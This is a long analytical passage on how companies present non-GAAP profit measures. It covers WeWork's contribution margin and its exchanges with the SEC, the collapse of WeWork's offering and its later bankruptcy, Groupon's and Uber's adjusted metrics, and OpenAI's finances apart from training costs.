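Skadden argued that spending on unopened buildings is an investment, because those buildings do not yet serve anyone. Even if that is right, the office business would still have had a gross loss. Skadden told the staff that most of the company's $256 million of depreciation came from providing office space, so that portion was more than $128 million, which exceeds the $116 million.

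Cravath said WeWork would stop using the phrase "non-GAAP gross profit" and would continue to reconcile contribution margin to its operating loss. This comparison was harsher in one way, because the operating loss was $1.37 billion. But most of the difference was head-office and growth spending, which WeWork could describe as spending on expansion. A gross loss would have been harder to explain, because it would have cast doubt on whether the buildings themselves made money.

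### Other claims about WeWork's buildings

A separate comment was about adjusted EBITDA, which WeWork's *S1* also gave both with and without the GAAP straight-line lease adjustment. This measure subtracts head-office and growth costs, as well as rent on unopened buildings. For the first half of 2019, it was a loss of $935 million with the adjustment and $511 million without it. Here the staff asked WeWork only to stop adding back the lease cost, not to remove the measure.

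The regulator's staff also questioned a chart in which locations seemed to "breakeven" before they opened to members, and Skadden said WeWork had deleted it. On another page, WeWork estimated future profits for a group of buildings by multiplying 273,000 desks by average revenue of $6,320 per member and applying its 30% target margin, which implies about $518 million a year. The staff asked how WeWork could realistically assume that every desk was occupied, and WeWork removed that calculation too.

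The staff asked how many of WeWork's mature locations were profitable and brought in more cash than they spent. Skadden first replied that WeWork had revised the text, but the staff asked again for the number or percentage. Investors would have learned more about WeWork's buildings from that figure than from either version of contribution margin.

### The compromise

Cravath maintained that both versions were lawful but, citing WeWork's "desire to find a course forward", offered to drop the version that counted rent as it came due. The prospectus would give contribution margin only with full lease cost included, and would show the size of the straight-line adjustment next to it. Cravath made the same offer for adjusted EBITDA.

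The staff's next letter, on September 11, no longer asked WeWork to remove contribution margin. It made five narrower requests:

- Make clear that the figure covers all locations together and says nothing about individual ones.
- Change the name to show that it measures profit at the level of the buildings.
- Drop the words "including non-cash GAAP straight-line lease cost" from the title.
- Remove the margin percentages, or give the comparable GAAP figures at least equal prominence.
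- Take the straight-line adjustment out of the bar charts.

The charts Cravath proposed showed the $198 million adjustment as a separate block next to the $142 million, so anyone could add the two and get the old figure. The long title was also a problem because it made the ordinary treatment of rent look like a special case.

The request about individual locations was also useful because the prospectus gave only totals, which concealed large differences between markets. In August, WeWork had said it used the measure "on a location by location basis". In the second quarter of 2019, the margin with GAAP lease cost was 10% overall and about 18% in WeWork's seven largest developed markets. Those markets brought in about half of its revenue in the first half of the year, so the margin elsewhere was probably only about 2%.

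The SEC had challenged both the calculation and the label. It dropped its demand that WeWork remove the measure, and in its September letter it did not repeat its objection about landlords' contributions or insist on a gross profit figure. Business Insider described the SEC as having relented, but WeWork had offered to give up the version the staff most objected to, which would have cut its reported building profit for the half-year by 58%. The revised measure that the SEC eventually allowed still left out marketing, the head office, depreciation and unopened buildings.

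This was not final approval. The staff had said they might comment further, and WeWork called off the offering later that month.

Even under the compromise, a loan contract would still have used the disputed version of contribution margin. WeWork was arranging up to $6 billion of credit that depended on the share sale, and the lenders would have required a minimum contribution margin that counted rent when it was due. Cravath cited the lenders' use of the measure as evidence that it was useful. That is better evidence of its usefulness to lenders, who can negotiate their own terms and ask for more information, than to members of the public buying shares.

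By October 11, WeWork was using the name "location contribution margin" in a presentation, and the figure included straight-line lease cost. WeWork had adopted the staff's main changes even though it no longer had an offering for them to review.

### An SEC accountant's criticism

In December 2019, Patrick Gilmore, a deputy chief accountant in the SEC division that had reviewed the prospectus, criticized a subleasing company at an accounting conference without naming it. According to Business Insider, he said the company had promoted a "tailored" contribution margin while its gross margin was negative, and added, "It was eye-opening." Marcum's *Overview* also reported that he discussed individually tailored measures at that year's conference of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants.

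Gilmore complained about the length of WeWork's justification for its measure. He said that if the explanation is that complex, "you probably want to rethink that measure". WeWork's questions and answers on contribution margin ran to eight pages, and Cravath had relied on them to argue that the measure could not mislead anyone.

His test is a little unfair to WeWork, since rent-free periods are complicated under any accounting method. It takes some explaining why a company should record $92.50 of rent in a month when it owes nothing. The comparison with gross margin is a stronger criticism because it is about more than the timing of rent. It shows that in the first half of 2019 members were not paying enough to cover the cost of the space, including the furniture.

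## Why the offering failed and what became of WeWork's margins

In January 2019 SoftBank invested another $2 billion in WeWork at a valuation of $47 billion. By mid-September, WeWork's lawyers and the SEC were still discussing contribution margin, and journalists were reporting that public investors might accept a valuation of about $10 billion.

| Date | Event | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | SoftBank's investment | $47 billion |
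| September 2019 | Postponed offering | About $10 billion |
| October 2019 | SoftBank's rescue | About $8 billion |
| October 2021 | Stock market listing | $7.9 billion |

WeWork postponed the offering on September 17 and withdrew it by the end of the month. Adam Neumann, its co-founder, resigned as chief executive on September 24 and gave up majority control of the votes. In October SoftBank agreed to rescue the company with new loans and share purchases, and offered Neumann a package worth close to $1.7 billion to leave the board. On November 6 SoftBank wrote off $9.2 billion of the $10.3 billion it had invested in WeWork. Later that month WeWork laid off 2,400 people, almost a fifth of its staff.

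Two years later WeWork went public by merging with BowX, a listed company that existed only to buy another business. WeWork filed for bankruptcy on November 6, 2023. When it emerged from bankruptcy in 2024, an affiliate of the property software company Yardi owned 60%, SoftBank owned 20% and other investors owned the rest.

### What put investors off

Neumann's control of the company was an obvious problem. According to *WeWork’s Prospectus* (Schulman, 2019), SoftBank owned about as many shares as Neumann, but nearly all of his carried 20 votes each and SoftBank's carried one. He had also taken about $700 million out of his shares before the offering. *What WeWork’s IPO Prospectus Tells Us About Its Business* (Marinova, 2019) covered criticism of this and of a corporate structure that gave him tax benefits.

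He was also WeWork's landlord in four buildings that he partly owned, and the company had signed three of those leases almost immediately after he bought his stake. These leases made up only 0.5% of its future rent, so they could hardly have ruined the company. But they gave investors a reason to wonder whose interests he would put first, as did the $5.9 million WeWork paid for the "We" trademark to a company he and other founders owned.

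WeWork tried to fix this. Neumann returned the trademark money, and on September 13 the company announced that its board could choose a new chief executive, that none of Neumann's relatives would sit on the board, and that he would give WeWork any profit from his property deals with it. It postponed the offering four days later. The changes may have come too late, or investors may have disliked the business as well as the founder.

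They had good reason to worry about cash. WeWork had $2.4 billion on June 30, 2019, and its operations and construction used $3.9 billion that year. At that rate, its cash would last about seven months without new money. Baker and Huet reported that the banks had to provide the $6 billion of credit only if the offering raised at least $3 billion. To raise that much, WeWork would have had to sell about 6% of the company if it was valued at $45 billion before the offering, but almost a quarter if it was valued at $10 billion.

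Sraders (2019) reported in *5 Things to Watch for as You Read WeWork's IPO Filing* that analysts doubted the company's $47 billion valuation and its model of taking long leases and renting the space out for short terms. According to Bisnow, most members could leave with as little as a month's notice.

### $34 billion or $47 billion of rent

Reports from 2019 give WeWork's lease commitments as $33.9 billion, $34 billion or $47 billion. The main difference is the date.

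WeWork's audited accounts list $34.0 billion of minimum rent on its operating leases at December 31, 2018. *The We Company Faces Another Dilemma Ahead Of IPO* (Ali, 2019) gives about the same figure, citing The Wall Street Journal. The $33.9 billion in other reports is almost certainly the same amount, apart from rounding or some small item. The prospectus gives $47.2 billion at June 30, 2019. Both are totals of future rent, with no discount for payments due years later.

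WeWork therefore seems to have added about $13 billion of commitments in six months. Its commitments grew by 39%, faster than the 24% growth in its open locations (from 410 to 507), because it signs leases well before buildings open. A small part of the increase may come from a change in definition, since the later figure also includes finance leases, which accountants treat more like purchases.

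City A.M.'s *We burn cash* gave a third figure, $17.9 billion of long-term lease obligations. This is the balance-sheet amount, which discounts future payments and leaves out leases that haven't started. It is a different measure from the $18 billion of total future rent that WeWork reported in early 2018.

Critics often set the $47 billion of rent against the $4 billion that members had committed to pay. FSInsight's *Will WE Work?* commented that this left "not much cushion". The ratio exaggerates the problem, because it compares many years of rent with short memberships that many members would renew. (Anthropic's long-term commitments to buy compute raise a similar question.) A single year gives a better comparison. In 2020 WeWork owed $2.8 billion in rent and had $3.4 billion of revenue, which also had to cover staff, cleaning, electricity and everything else.

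### How much the measure explains

Community-adjusted EBITDA probably explains only a little of the failure. It had been public and widely mocked for nine months when SoftBank invested at a $47 billion valuation. The SEC's objections to the metric that replaced it cannot have frightened investors in September, because the SEC's letters came out only after the offering had failed.

The measure could not have justified the price either. WeWork's community-adjusted EBITDA for 2018 was $467 million, so a buyer at $47 billion was paying 100 times even this generous version of its profit. That price made sense only if the buyer expected enormous growth, as the board seems to have done. Schulman reported that the board gave WeWork's leaders options that depended on the company's market value reaching $50 billion, $72 billion and $90 billion.

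The measure contributed to the loss of trust. FSInsight's analyst was "always wary of new fangled metrics", particularly in share offerings, and found this one more worrying than the weak results. The prospectus also showed how much of the buildings' profit came from the treatment of rent, which may have lowered the price some investors would pay. But given its losses, leases and founder, WeWork would have found it very hard to sell shares at a $47 billion valuation even if it had published only GAAP figures.

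### Whether the buildings could pay for the head office

WeWork's measures implied that the buildings' profits would one day cover the company's other costs. The prospectus said WeWork could become profitable if it "stopped investing in our growth" and let its existing locations mature. WeWork started to cut back in late 2019, so the claim can be tested.

The following figures come from WeWork's 2021 registration statement or are calculated from it. Building profit means membership and service revenue less the cost of running open buildings. Company-wide costs are selling, general and administrative expenses, excluding the direct costs of WeWork's other businesses.

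| $ million | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | First half of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building profit with GAAP lease cost | 206 | 300 | −410 | −454 |
| Margin | 12% | 10% | −13% | −40% |
| Building profit with rent as due | 474 | 712 | −29 | −323 |
| Margin | 28% | 23% | −1% | −28% |
| Company-wide costs | 1,185 | 2,409 | 1,356 | 467 |
| Adjusted EBITDA | −1,172 | −2,201 | −1,883 | −895 |
| Net loss | −1,927 | −3,775 | −3,834 | −2,985 |
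| Occupancy at end of period | 80% | 73% | 46% | 52% |

The 2018 building profits differ slightly from those in the prospectus, probably because WeWork later regrouped some costs.

In 2019 WeWork moved further from keeping its promise. After the full lease cost, profit from its buildings covered 17% of company-wide costs in 2018 and 12% in 2019. Some of the extra cost was unusual, including a buyback of employees' shares above fair value and $95 million spent on the failed offering and related financing. But without the main one-off items, company-wide costs were about 61% of revenue in both years, even though WeWork had almost doubled in size.

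WeWork argued that most of these costs paid for growth, and it was largely right. It sold its side businesses, cut staff and slowed its openings, and by the first half of 2021 company-wide costs were running at about $930 million a year, down from $2.4 billion. Some of that saving was temporary, because WeWork had delayed marketing during the pandemic. It warned that it might have to spend more to refill its mature locations, although it had earlier presented marketing as mainly a cost of opening new ones.

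By then the buildings were losing money. To see whether WeWork could have kept the promise without the pandemic, suppose it had stopped growing at the end of 2019 with its 802,000 desks, filled 80% of them, and brought in $6,320 per member, the average in its prospectus. Revenue from members would have been about $4.1 billion. Its mature buildings had a margin of 24% in early 2019, counting rent as it came due, so at that margin the buildings would have earned roughly $970 million.

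That covers $930 million of company-wide costs and leaves $40 million for replacing worn-out furniture and paying interest, which was $331 million in 2020. If every building had reached WeWork's 30% target, the buildings would have earned about $1.2 billion, and the company would still have fallen slightly short of paying its interest. (Part of that interest was on money SoftBank lent in the rescue, but with $2.4 billion in cash, WeWork would have needed to borrow from somebody.) WeWork could have kept its promise, but only with full buildings, stable prices and very deep cuts. Prices were already slipping, with average revenue per member down 4% in 2019.

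### What the pandemic changed

The pandemic sharply worsened the buildings' results. Occupancy fell from 73% in December 2019 to 46% a year later. Rent due on open buildings rose by $952 million in 2020, or 56%, while revenue from members rose by only 2%.

WeWork had committed itself to most of that extra rent before the pandemic. It opened 300 locations in 2019, and rent came due as their free months ended. In an ordinary year, those buildings would have been filling up. To keep its 2019 margin, WeWork would have needed about $800 million more revenue from members in 2020 than it received. It is reasonable to blame the pandemic for most of that shortfall, and so for most of the swing from a $300 million building profit to a $410 million loss.

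But WeWork as a whole was already losing money before the pandemic. It lost $3.8 billion in 2019 and about the same in 2020, although large one-off gains and write-downs affected both years. In 2019, profit from its buildings fell $2.1 billion short of company-wide costs.

Some of the buildings were already in trouble in 2019. WeWork's Chinese business had $229 million of revenue that year and spent $290 million on running its locations, which were 56% full in December. Losses like these were not visible in the company-wide totals in the prospectus.

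The rent adjustment made WeWork's results look better even during the collapse. By community-adjusted EBITDA, its buildings almost broke even in 2020, but they lost $410 million with the full lease cost included. In the first half of 2021, they lost $323 million even by community-adjusted EBITDA. Matt Levine had defended the measure in 2018 as a rough guide to what lenders could collect if WeWork stopped growing. When growth did stop, tenants' payments no longer covered the rent WeWork paid.

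### Close to break-even, then bankrupt

WeWork spent 2020 and 2021 getting out of leases. It closed 24 locations in 2020 and ended the leases of 59 more in the first half of 2021, along with 85 that had never opened. It also renegotiated hundreds of other leases. These changes cut about $6.9 billion from its future rent.

When WeWork left a building, it abandoned the walls, wiring and desks inside. It wrote off $797 million of these assets in 2020 and another $511 million in the first half of 2021. Adjusted EBITDA, now one of its two main non-GAAP measures, excluded both these write-offs and depreciation, so the cost of fitting out those offices never reduced adjusted profit, either while WeWork used them or when it gave them up. However, WeWork kept the concession it had offered the SEC in 2019 and no longer excluded straight-line lease cost.

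The merger with BowX priced WeWork at $10 a share, or $7.9 billion. Holders of nearly a third of BowX's public shares took their money back instead of accepting WeWork stock. Sacra's *WeWork* argued that the price ignored more than $40 billion of leases and that counting them as debt would make the shares worthless. That total was undiscounted, but even the discounted value on WeWork's balance sheet, about $20 billion in June 2021, was two and a half times the price of the whole company.

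Adjusted EBITDA improved quickly after the listing. In the second quarter of 2023 it was a loss of $36 million, while the net loss was $397 million. Occupancy had recovered to about 72%, close to its level before the pandemic. By adjusted EBITDA, WeWork had nearly kept its promise, since income from its buildings almost covered the cost of its head office.

The $361 million difference between the two figures includes interest, depreciation and restructuring costs. WeWork had borrowed heavily to survive its earlier losses, and it had to pay the interest in cash. The pandemic contributed to that debt and to weaker demand for offices, and these effects may have lasted after occupancy recovered. Still, WeWork could not cover its costs even with occupancy back to roughly its 2019 level and a much smaller head office.

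Four months after that quarter ended, WeWork and many of its subsidiaries filed for Chapter 11 protection in New Jersey, according to the *Affidavit of Trish Barrett* (2023), submitted to a Canadian court. Chapter 11 lets a company reject leases it no longer wants and limits what landlords can claim in return. WeWork used it to cancel or renegotiate hundreds more leases.

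## Groupon and Uber: two other companies that left out the cost of growth

Before WeWork did, Groupon suggested that it would make money if it stopped paying to grow. It argued this in 2011, when it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Uber made a milder version of the argument in 2019. Both companies later cut this spending, so we can check what happened to their profits.

### Groupon's profit before marketing

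Groupon, which started in Chicago in October 2008, emailed people discount offers from local businesses. A subscriber might pay $20 for a voucher worth $40 at a restaurant, and Groupon kept part of the $20. Its subscriber list grew from 1.8 million at the end of 2009 to 50.6 million a year later, largely through online advertising.

Groupon filed its prospectus on June 2, 2011. In a letter to investors, chief executive Andrew Mason introduced "adjusted consolidated segment operating income", or adjusted CSOI, which he described as "our operating profitability before marketing costs incurred for long-term growth" (Fortune, *No discount Groupon files for 750 million IPO*, 2011). By this measure, Groupon earned $60.6 million in 2010 (CNNMoney, 2011).

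The costs in the table come from Groupon's *Amendment No. 7 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2011), a later version of the prospectus. Small differences are due to rounding.

| 2010 | Added back, $ million | Result, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Operating loss under GAAP | | −420.3 |
| Acquisition costs | 203.2 | −217.2 |
| Stock-based compensation | 36.2 | −181.0 (CSOI) |
| Online marketing to win subscribers | 241.5 | 60.6 (adjusted CSOI) |

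Groupon had a good reason to leave out the acquisition costs. In May 2010 it bought CityDeal, a similar European company, and promised the sellers extra shares if the business met its targets. Those shares rose in value before Groupon handed them over, and under GAAP it had to count the increase as an expense. The expense used no cash and was unlikely to recur on that scale.

Online marketing did use cash, and Groupon spent more on it every year. It spent $466.5 million in the first nine months of 2011.

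Groupon's adjusted CSOI still included the cost of its sales staff, its head office and about $49 million of other marketing in 2010. Sequence Inc., a forensic accounting firm, therefore exaggerated when it called adjusted CSOI "basically a measure that excludes the company's expenses".

### The SEC's question about lost customers

Groupon argued that it could choose how much to spend on attracting new subscribers. In a passage that Vator reprinted, the company said the cost depended on "the amount of subscriber growth we wish to pursue" and that little of it related to existing subscribers. Once people had signed up, Groupon could reach them cheaply with a daily email.

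On June 29, the SEC's staff first asked Groupon to justify leaving recurring marketing costs out of a profit measure, according to Audit Analytics' *Non-GAAP measures useful tool or red flag*. Groupon responded by adding warnings about the measure. The law professor Larry Ribstein, who questioned the SEC's objection, noted in *Groupon's tmi* (2011) that Groupon now told investors not to use the figure to value the company.

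The warnings did not satisfy the SEC's staff, who wrote on July 22 that leaving out online marketing was "potentially misleading" and told Groupon to stop. On August 10, Groupon (2011) replied that it had removed adjusted CSOI from the prospectus, except for a mention in Mason's letter.

The staff then questioned Mason's claim in the letter that the cost of acquiring subscribers would "end" once rapid expansion was over. This was Groupon's largest recurring operating expense in 2010, apart from the cost of goods sold. The staff asked whether Groupon really expected it to fall to zero, and how the company would replace the customers it lost.

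In September, Groupon (2011) replied that it expected the cost to "decline significantly" rather than disappear. It said the cut would not hurt business with existing customers, and that word of mouth already accounted for about 40% of subscriber growth. Mason softened his letter to match, but still told investors to rely on "whatever metrics make you comfortable".

The staff's question about lost customers was the important one, and Groupon answered only part of it. It explained where new subscribers might come from, but not how many existing ones would stop buying.

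### Groupon after the listing

Groupon started cutting its spending on winning subscribers before it went public in November 2011. It spent $345.1 million in the first half of that year, a figure the SEC's staff cited in a later exchange with Groupon. Subtracting that from the nine-month total leaves about $121 million for the third quarter, down from roughly $180 million in the first quarter. The spending fell from 50% of revenue in the first half to 28% in the third quarter.

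Groupon kept cutting after the listing, and its total marketing expense fell from about $768 million in 2011 to $337 million in 2012. Groupon's 2012 annual report shows that revenue still rose 45% to $2.3 billion and active customers rose 22%. The company went from a GAAP operating loss of $233 million to a profit of $99 million. So Mason was right that Groupon could spend much less on marketing without an immediate fall in sales.

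Groupon's first sign of profit was the $15.0 million in operating income it announced for the fourth quarter of 2011. In March 2012, it revised that figure to a loss of about the same size, mainly because it had underestimated refunds.

Adjusted CSOI had also made Groupon look much more profitable than it turned out to be. Adding online marketing back to the results for the first nine months of 2011 gives a profit of $304 million, or 27% of revenue. In 2012, Groupon's GAAP operating profit was 4% of revenue. Stock-based compensation explains some of the gap, but Groupon also kept spending on marketing, and its other costs were high.

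Groupon's revenue rose about fivefold in 2011, 45% in 2012 and only about 10% in 2013. It peaked at a little over $3 billion in the mid-2010s and had fallen to about $500 million by 2023. Revenue fell partly because Groupon stopped selling goods itself, whose full price it had counted as revenue, but the number of customers also fell sharply.

### Uber's contribution margin

Uber (2019) reported a "Core Platform Contribution Margin" of 9% for 2018. The core platform was mainly its rides and its meal-delivery service, Uber Eats. Uber subtracted the direct costs of these services, including sales and marketing, from their revenue. This made its measure stricter than Groupon's, which left out most marketing, and in one respect stricter than WeWork's, which left out the costs of marketing and expansion.

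Uber mostly left out spending on future products and on the company as a whole. That included self-driving cars, freight, electric bikes and scooters, and the research and head-office costs it hadn't assigned to rides or meals. The amounts below are approximate.

| 2018 | Added back, $ billion | Result, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Operating loss under GAAP | | −3.0 |
| Depreciation, stock-based compensation, legal settlements and similar items | 1.2 | −1.8 (adjusted EBITDA) |
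| Unassigned research and head-office costs, self-driving cars, newer businesses and operations Uber had left | 2.7 | 0.9 (contribution profit) |

Net income was a worse guide than any of these figures. Uber reported net income of $1.0 billion in 2018, after losing $4.0 billion in 2017, because it recorded large gains from exchanging its Russian and Southeast Asian operations for stakes in other companies. Hubert Horan, a transport consultant, argued that the prospectus overstated the year's improvement by $5 billion, which is the entire reported improvement. That seems a little harsh, since adjusted EBITDA excludes such gains and still improved by about $0.8 billion. Horan (2019), in *Can Uber Ever Deliver?*, also put Uber's losses over the previous four years at roughly $14 billion.

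Stratechery's *Uber Questions* instead criticized Uber for combining results from rich countries with those from emerging markets, and rides with meal delivery. Nobody could tell whether its older ride businesses made money and paid for expansion elsewhere, or were losing money too.

Just after going public, Uber reported that its contribution margin had fallen from 17.9% in the first quarter of 2018 to −4.5% a year later, even though the value of customers' bookings had risen by 34%. The measure did show investors this one problem, because it counted the discounts and bonuses Uber was using to compete for riders, drivers and restaurants. A version without those costs would probably have kept rising.

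### How Uber reached an operating profit

Uber made its first annual operating profit, $1.1 billion, in 2023, after a $1.8 billion loss the year before, according to City A.M.'s *Uber reports first ever full-year operating profit*. Its operating losses from 2019 to 2022 totaled about $19 billion, including a very large charge for employees' shares when it went public. An investor who correctly expected Uber to become profitable would still have had to wait through bigger losses than those in the prospectus.

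The most obvious change over those years was Uber's size. Customers' bookings grew from $49.8 billion in 2018 to $137.9 billion in 2023, so Uber could spread its head-office and software costs over far more trips. Meal delivery expanded rapidly during the pandemic, while rides collapsed and then recovered.

Uber also got rid of some of the projects whose costs contribution margin had left out. In April 2019, investors agreed to put $1.0 billion into its self-driving unit at a valuation of $7.25 billion. By the end of 2020, Uber had agreed to give the unit to Aurora, another developer, in exchange for shares, and to invest $400 million in Aurora. Earlier that year, it had transferred its bikes and scooters to Lime. The rides continued after Uber stopped paying for these projects, so their costs were separate from the cost of running a ride service.

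Higher prices and smaller incentives probably also mattered, though their effect is hard to measure. Uber subtracts most driver bonuses from its revenue, so cutting them increases the share of each booking that it keeps. Excluding freight, where Uber counts nearly the whole price as revenue, that share rose from about 22% in 2018 to 24% in the last quarter of 2023, calculated from figures in PhocusWire and Constellation Research's *Uber Q4 strong, eyes platform expansion*. On 2023 bookings, two percentage points are worth more than $2.5 billion, over twice Uber's operating profit that year. But some of the increase came from a change in how Uber records fares in Britain, which had nothing to do with what riders paid or drivers earned.

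Even in this successful year, Uber's adjusted EBITDA was $4.1 billion, nearly four times its GAAP operating profit. Net income was $1.9 billion, but PhocusWire noted that it included a $1 billion benefit in the fourth quarter from revaluing Uber's investments in other companies.

Groupon and Uber both cut the spending they had described as optional, and both then reported an operating profit. Uber kept growing afterwards, while Groupon stalled and then shrank. One likely reason is that people used Uber more often, and a company whose customers return every week has less need to pay for new ones. The average Groupon customer bought 4.2 vouchers between the start of 2009 and September 2011. In late 2018, the average customer who used only one of Uber's two main services took 4.9 trips or deliveries a month. These figures exaggerate the difference, because Uber counted only people who were active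 that month, while Groupon counted everyone who had ever bought a voucher.

### What customer cohorts could have shown

Investors can test a claim about growth spending by following cohorts, groups of customers who joined in the same period. Suppose two companies each have 700 customers. Each customer brings in $1,000 a year after the cost of serving them, and each company spends $800,000 a year on marketing. Both companies lose $100,000 a year but can report a profit of $700,000 before marketing.

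At the first company, customers stay for years. At the second, half of them leave every year. If both companies stop marketing at the end of this year and gain no new customers, their profits look like this:

| | This year, before marketing | Next year | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers stay | $700,000 | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Half leave each year | $700,000 | $350,000 | $175,000 |

The second company needed most of its marketing spending just to stay the same size. Its profit before marketing doesn't show this, but a few years of cohort data would.

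Groupon published figures for one cohort, the 3.7 million North Americans who subscribed in the second quarter of 2010. It spent $18.0 million on online marketing to win them, and they brought in $92.8 million of revenue by the end of September 2011. The SEC's staff made Groupon move this example out of the prospectus summary because it needed so much explanation.

The example was encouraging, but it counted revenue rather than profit. In the first nine months of 2011, Groupon's costs apart from online marketing and acquisitions took up 78% of its revenue. At that rate, the cohort's revenue would have left about $20 million after those costs, slightly more than the $18.0 million Groupon had spent. This estimate may be too pessimistic for North America, since the company-wide costs included setting up in new countries.

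The total also hides the trend. After the first quarter, the cohort brought in $80 million over five quarters, an average of $16 million a quarter. Sales could have held steady at that level or fallen from $24 million to $8 million. Investors needed quarterly figures for this cohort and later ones to see whether the subscribers Groupon was paying to acquire were becoming less enthusiastic.

Groupon's results for individual cities also showed that growth was already slowing in its oldest markets. Fortune's *Groupon IPO mind the ratios* (2011) found that quarterly subscriber growth in Chicago had dropped from 81% to 37% within a year. By the third quarter of 2011 it was under 10%.

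| Chicago | Third quarter of 2010 | Third quarter of 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 750,118 | 2,066,886 |
| Customers' spending | $13.9 million | $28.3 million |
| Spending per subscriber | $22 | $14 |

Total spending doubled, which supported Groupon's case, but spending per subscriber fell by more than a third. Boston showed the same pattern. The newer subscribers may have been less interested, or the older ones may have grown tired of the offers. Either would be a reason to doubt that Groupon could stop advertising and keep its sales. Groupon didn't publish its revenue for each city, saying that doing so would help competitors, so investors couldn't check whether Chicago made a profit.

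Done carelessly, this test can make a company look worse than it is. *The terrible numbers that Groupon doesn't want you to focus on* (2011), a critical blog post, compared the $24.08 cost of winning each customer with revenue of $17.55 per customer. The revenue figure probably covers a single quarter, since Groupon's revenue in the third quarter of 2011 was about $15 per customer. If so, a customer who kept buying for another quarter would have brought in more than the cost of winning them.

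For Uber, the most useful check would have been separate results for rides in its older markets. Uber later published part of this, reporting that rides earned $742 million in adjusted EBITDA worldwide in the last quarter of 2019. Uber said this was $98 million more than the cost of its head office and shared software development. WeWork's buildings covered only 12% of company-wide costs that year. Uber's figure left out stock-based compensation, which was $243 million for the whole company, more than the $98 million surplus. But it was good evidence that the oldest part of the business could nearly support the company. Uber released it in February 2020, nine months after selling shares to the public at $45 each.

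## OpenAI: profitable apart from training?

OpenAI has made a claim much like Groupon's, leaving out training costs where Groupon left out marketing. On August 14, 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters at a dinner in San Francisco that the company was "profitable on inference". According to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025), he added, "If we didn't pay for training, we'd be a very profitable company."

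The statement about training is much stronger than the one about inference. OpenAI is profitable on inference if it charges more than it spends on running its finished models, but to be very profitable without training, it must also cover its sales staff, advertising, head office and all its other costs except training.

Altman said OpenAI would be "always training the next thing", though he thought it could probably make a profit and stay ahead if it had to. He was more careful than Groupon's Andrew Mason, who at first told investors that the cost of acquiring subscribers would end.

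OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, seems to have been less sure than Altman that inference was profitable. A journalist who described what was probably the same dinner recalled that Altman turned to Lightcap for confirmation that OpenAI made money on serving its existing models, and Lightcap answered that it was "pretty close".

In a podcast interview later in 2025, Altman made the milder claim that OpenAI would be profitable "way, way earlier" if its training costs were not growing so much, according to Search Engine Journal. He planned for revenue from inference to grow until it exceeded the cost of training.

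### The compute margin

In December 2025 the technology news site The Information reported a figure that seemed to support Altman. OpenAI's "compute margin" had reached 70% in October, up from 52% at the end of 2024 and about 35% in January 2024 (summarized in Bergen, 2025, *OpenAI sees better margins on business sales, report says*). This internal measure is the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users. At 70%, OpenAI spends $30 on compute for every $100 those users pay.

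The compute margin covers businesses and individual subscribers but leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT for free. According to TechSpot, only about 50 million of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users subscribe. The margin also leaves out the costs of marketing, the head office and research. OpenAI said it had not released the figures and declined to comment further.

A compute margin is useful for setting prices because it shows whether one more subscriber brings in more than they cost to serve. It is a poor guide to the whole company's profit because many subscribers start as free users, and OpenAI also has to serve the free users who never pay.

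OpenAI's adjusted gross margin, another internal figure, looked much worse. It fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, against a target of 46%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. Inference costs had quadrupled, partly because OpenAI had to buy expensive computing capacity at short notice. That probably raised the cost of serving paying users too, so free users are a likelier explanation for why this margin fell while the other rose. PitchBook (2026), a financial research firm, estimated that free users cost about $2.9 billion in inference and treated that cost as part of the 33% margin.

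### Two profit figures for investors

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both shown investors their profit with and without training costs. OpenAI's projections from early 2026, which The Decoder took from The Information, show how much difference leaving out training costs makes. The projections are for cash flow rather than profit, and the last row of the table adds the planned training costs back.

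| $ billion, projected | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 30 | 62 |
| Cash flow | −25 | −57 |
| Training | 32 | 65 |
| Cash flow before training | 7 | 8 |

OpenAI would bring in a modest amount of cash in both years before training, but training would make it use up $82 billion instead. Each year, it planned to spend slightly more than its entire revenue on training, so Altman's plan for inference to outgrow training would not start to work until after 2027. OpenAI expected positive cash flow of $39 billion in 2030.

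These projections have worsened quickly. OpenAI's forecast of the cash it would use in 2028 rose from $11 billion in early 2025 to $47 billion by the third quarter of 2025 and $85 billion by early 2026. Its revenue forecasts also rose, but its planned spending rose faster. The early 2026 forecasts add up to a net outflow of $179 billion for 2026 to 2030. According to Sacra, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 a projection of $278 billion for those years.

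### The audited accounts for 2025

In June 2026 Ed Zitron, a writer known for his criticism of the AI industry, published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts. The Financial Times verified them. The table uses the figures from his article *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, but puts research and development last. Small differences are due to rounding.

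| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | −2.65 | −7.50 |
| **Gross profit** | 1.05 | 5.57 |
| Sales and marketing | −1.11 | −5.73 |
| General and administrative | −0.91 | −1.57 |
| **Result before research** | −0.97 | −1.73 |
| Research and development | −7.81 | −19.18 |
| **Operating loss** | −8.78 | −20.92 |

OpenAI would have lost $1.73 billion in 2025 even if it had spent nothing on research. Its gross profit was slightly less than its sales and marketing costs, before counting the costs of its head office and of training models.

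Leaving out all research and development is also generous to Altman, who spoke only of training, because that category includes other costs, such as researchers' pay. OpenAI paid Microsoft, a large shareholder and its main supplier of compute, $10.59 billion for research and development. Zitron believes most of that was for training. Without that payment, OpenAI would still have had an operating loss of $10.3 billion. OpenAI also rented compute from other companies, so its loss without training was probably between $1.73 billion and $10.3 billion.

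Altman was therefore right about inference, at least for the year as a whole, but by GAAP he was wrong about training. He may have had a different measure in mind. If more than $1.73 billion of the costs outside research were stock-based compensation, OpenAI made a small profit before research and stock-based compensation. Making the company "very profitable" would take a much larger adjustment.

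OpenAI still lost money before research costs in 2025, but that loss fell from 26% of revenue in 2024 to 13%. Research spending fell from 211% of revenue to 147%, although it more than doubled in dollars. If OpenAI's sales continued to grow faster than its non-research costs, the business apart from research could soon make money.

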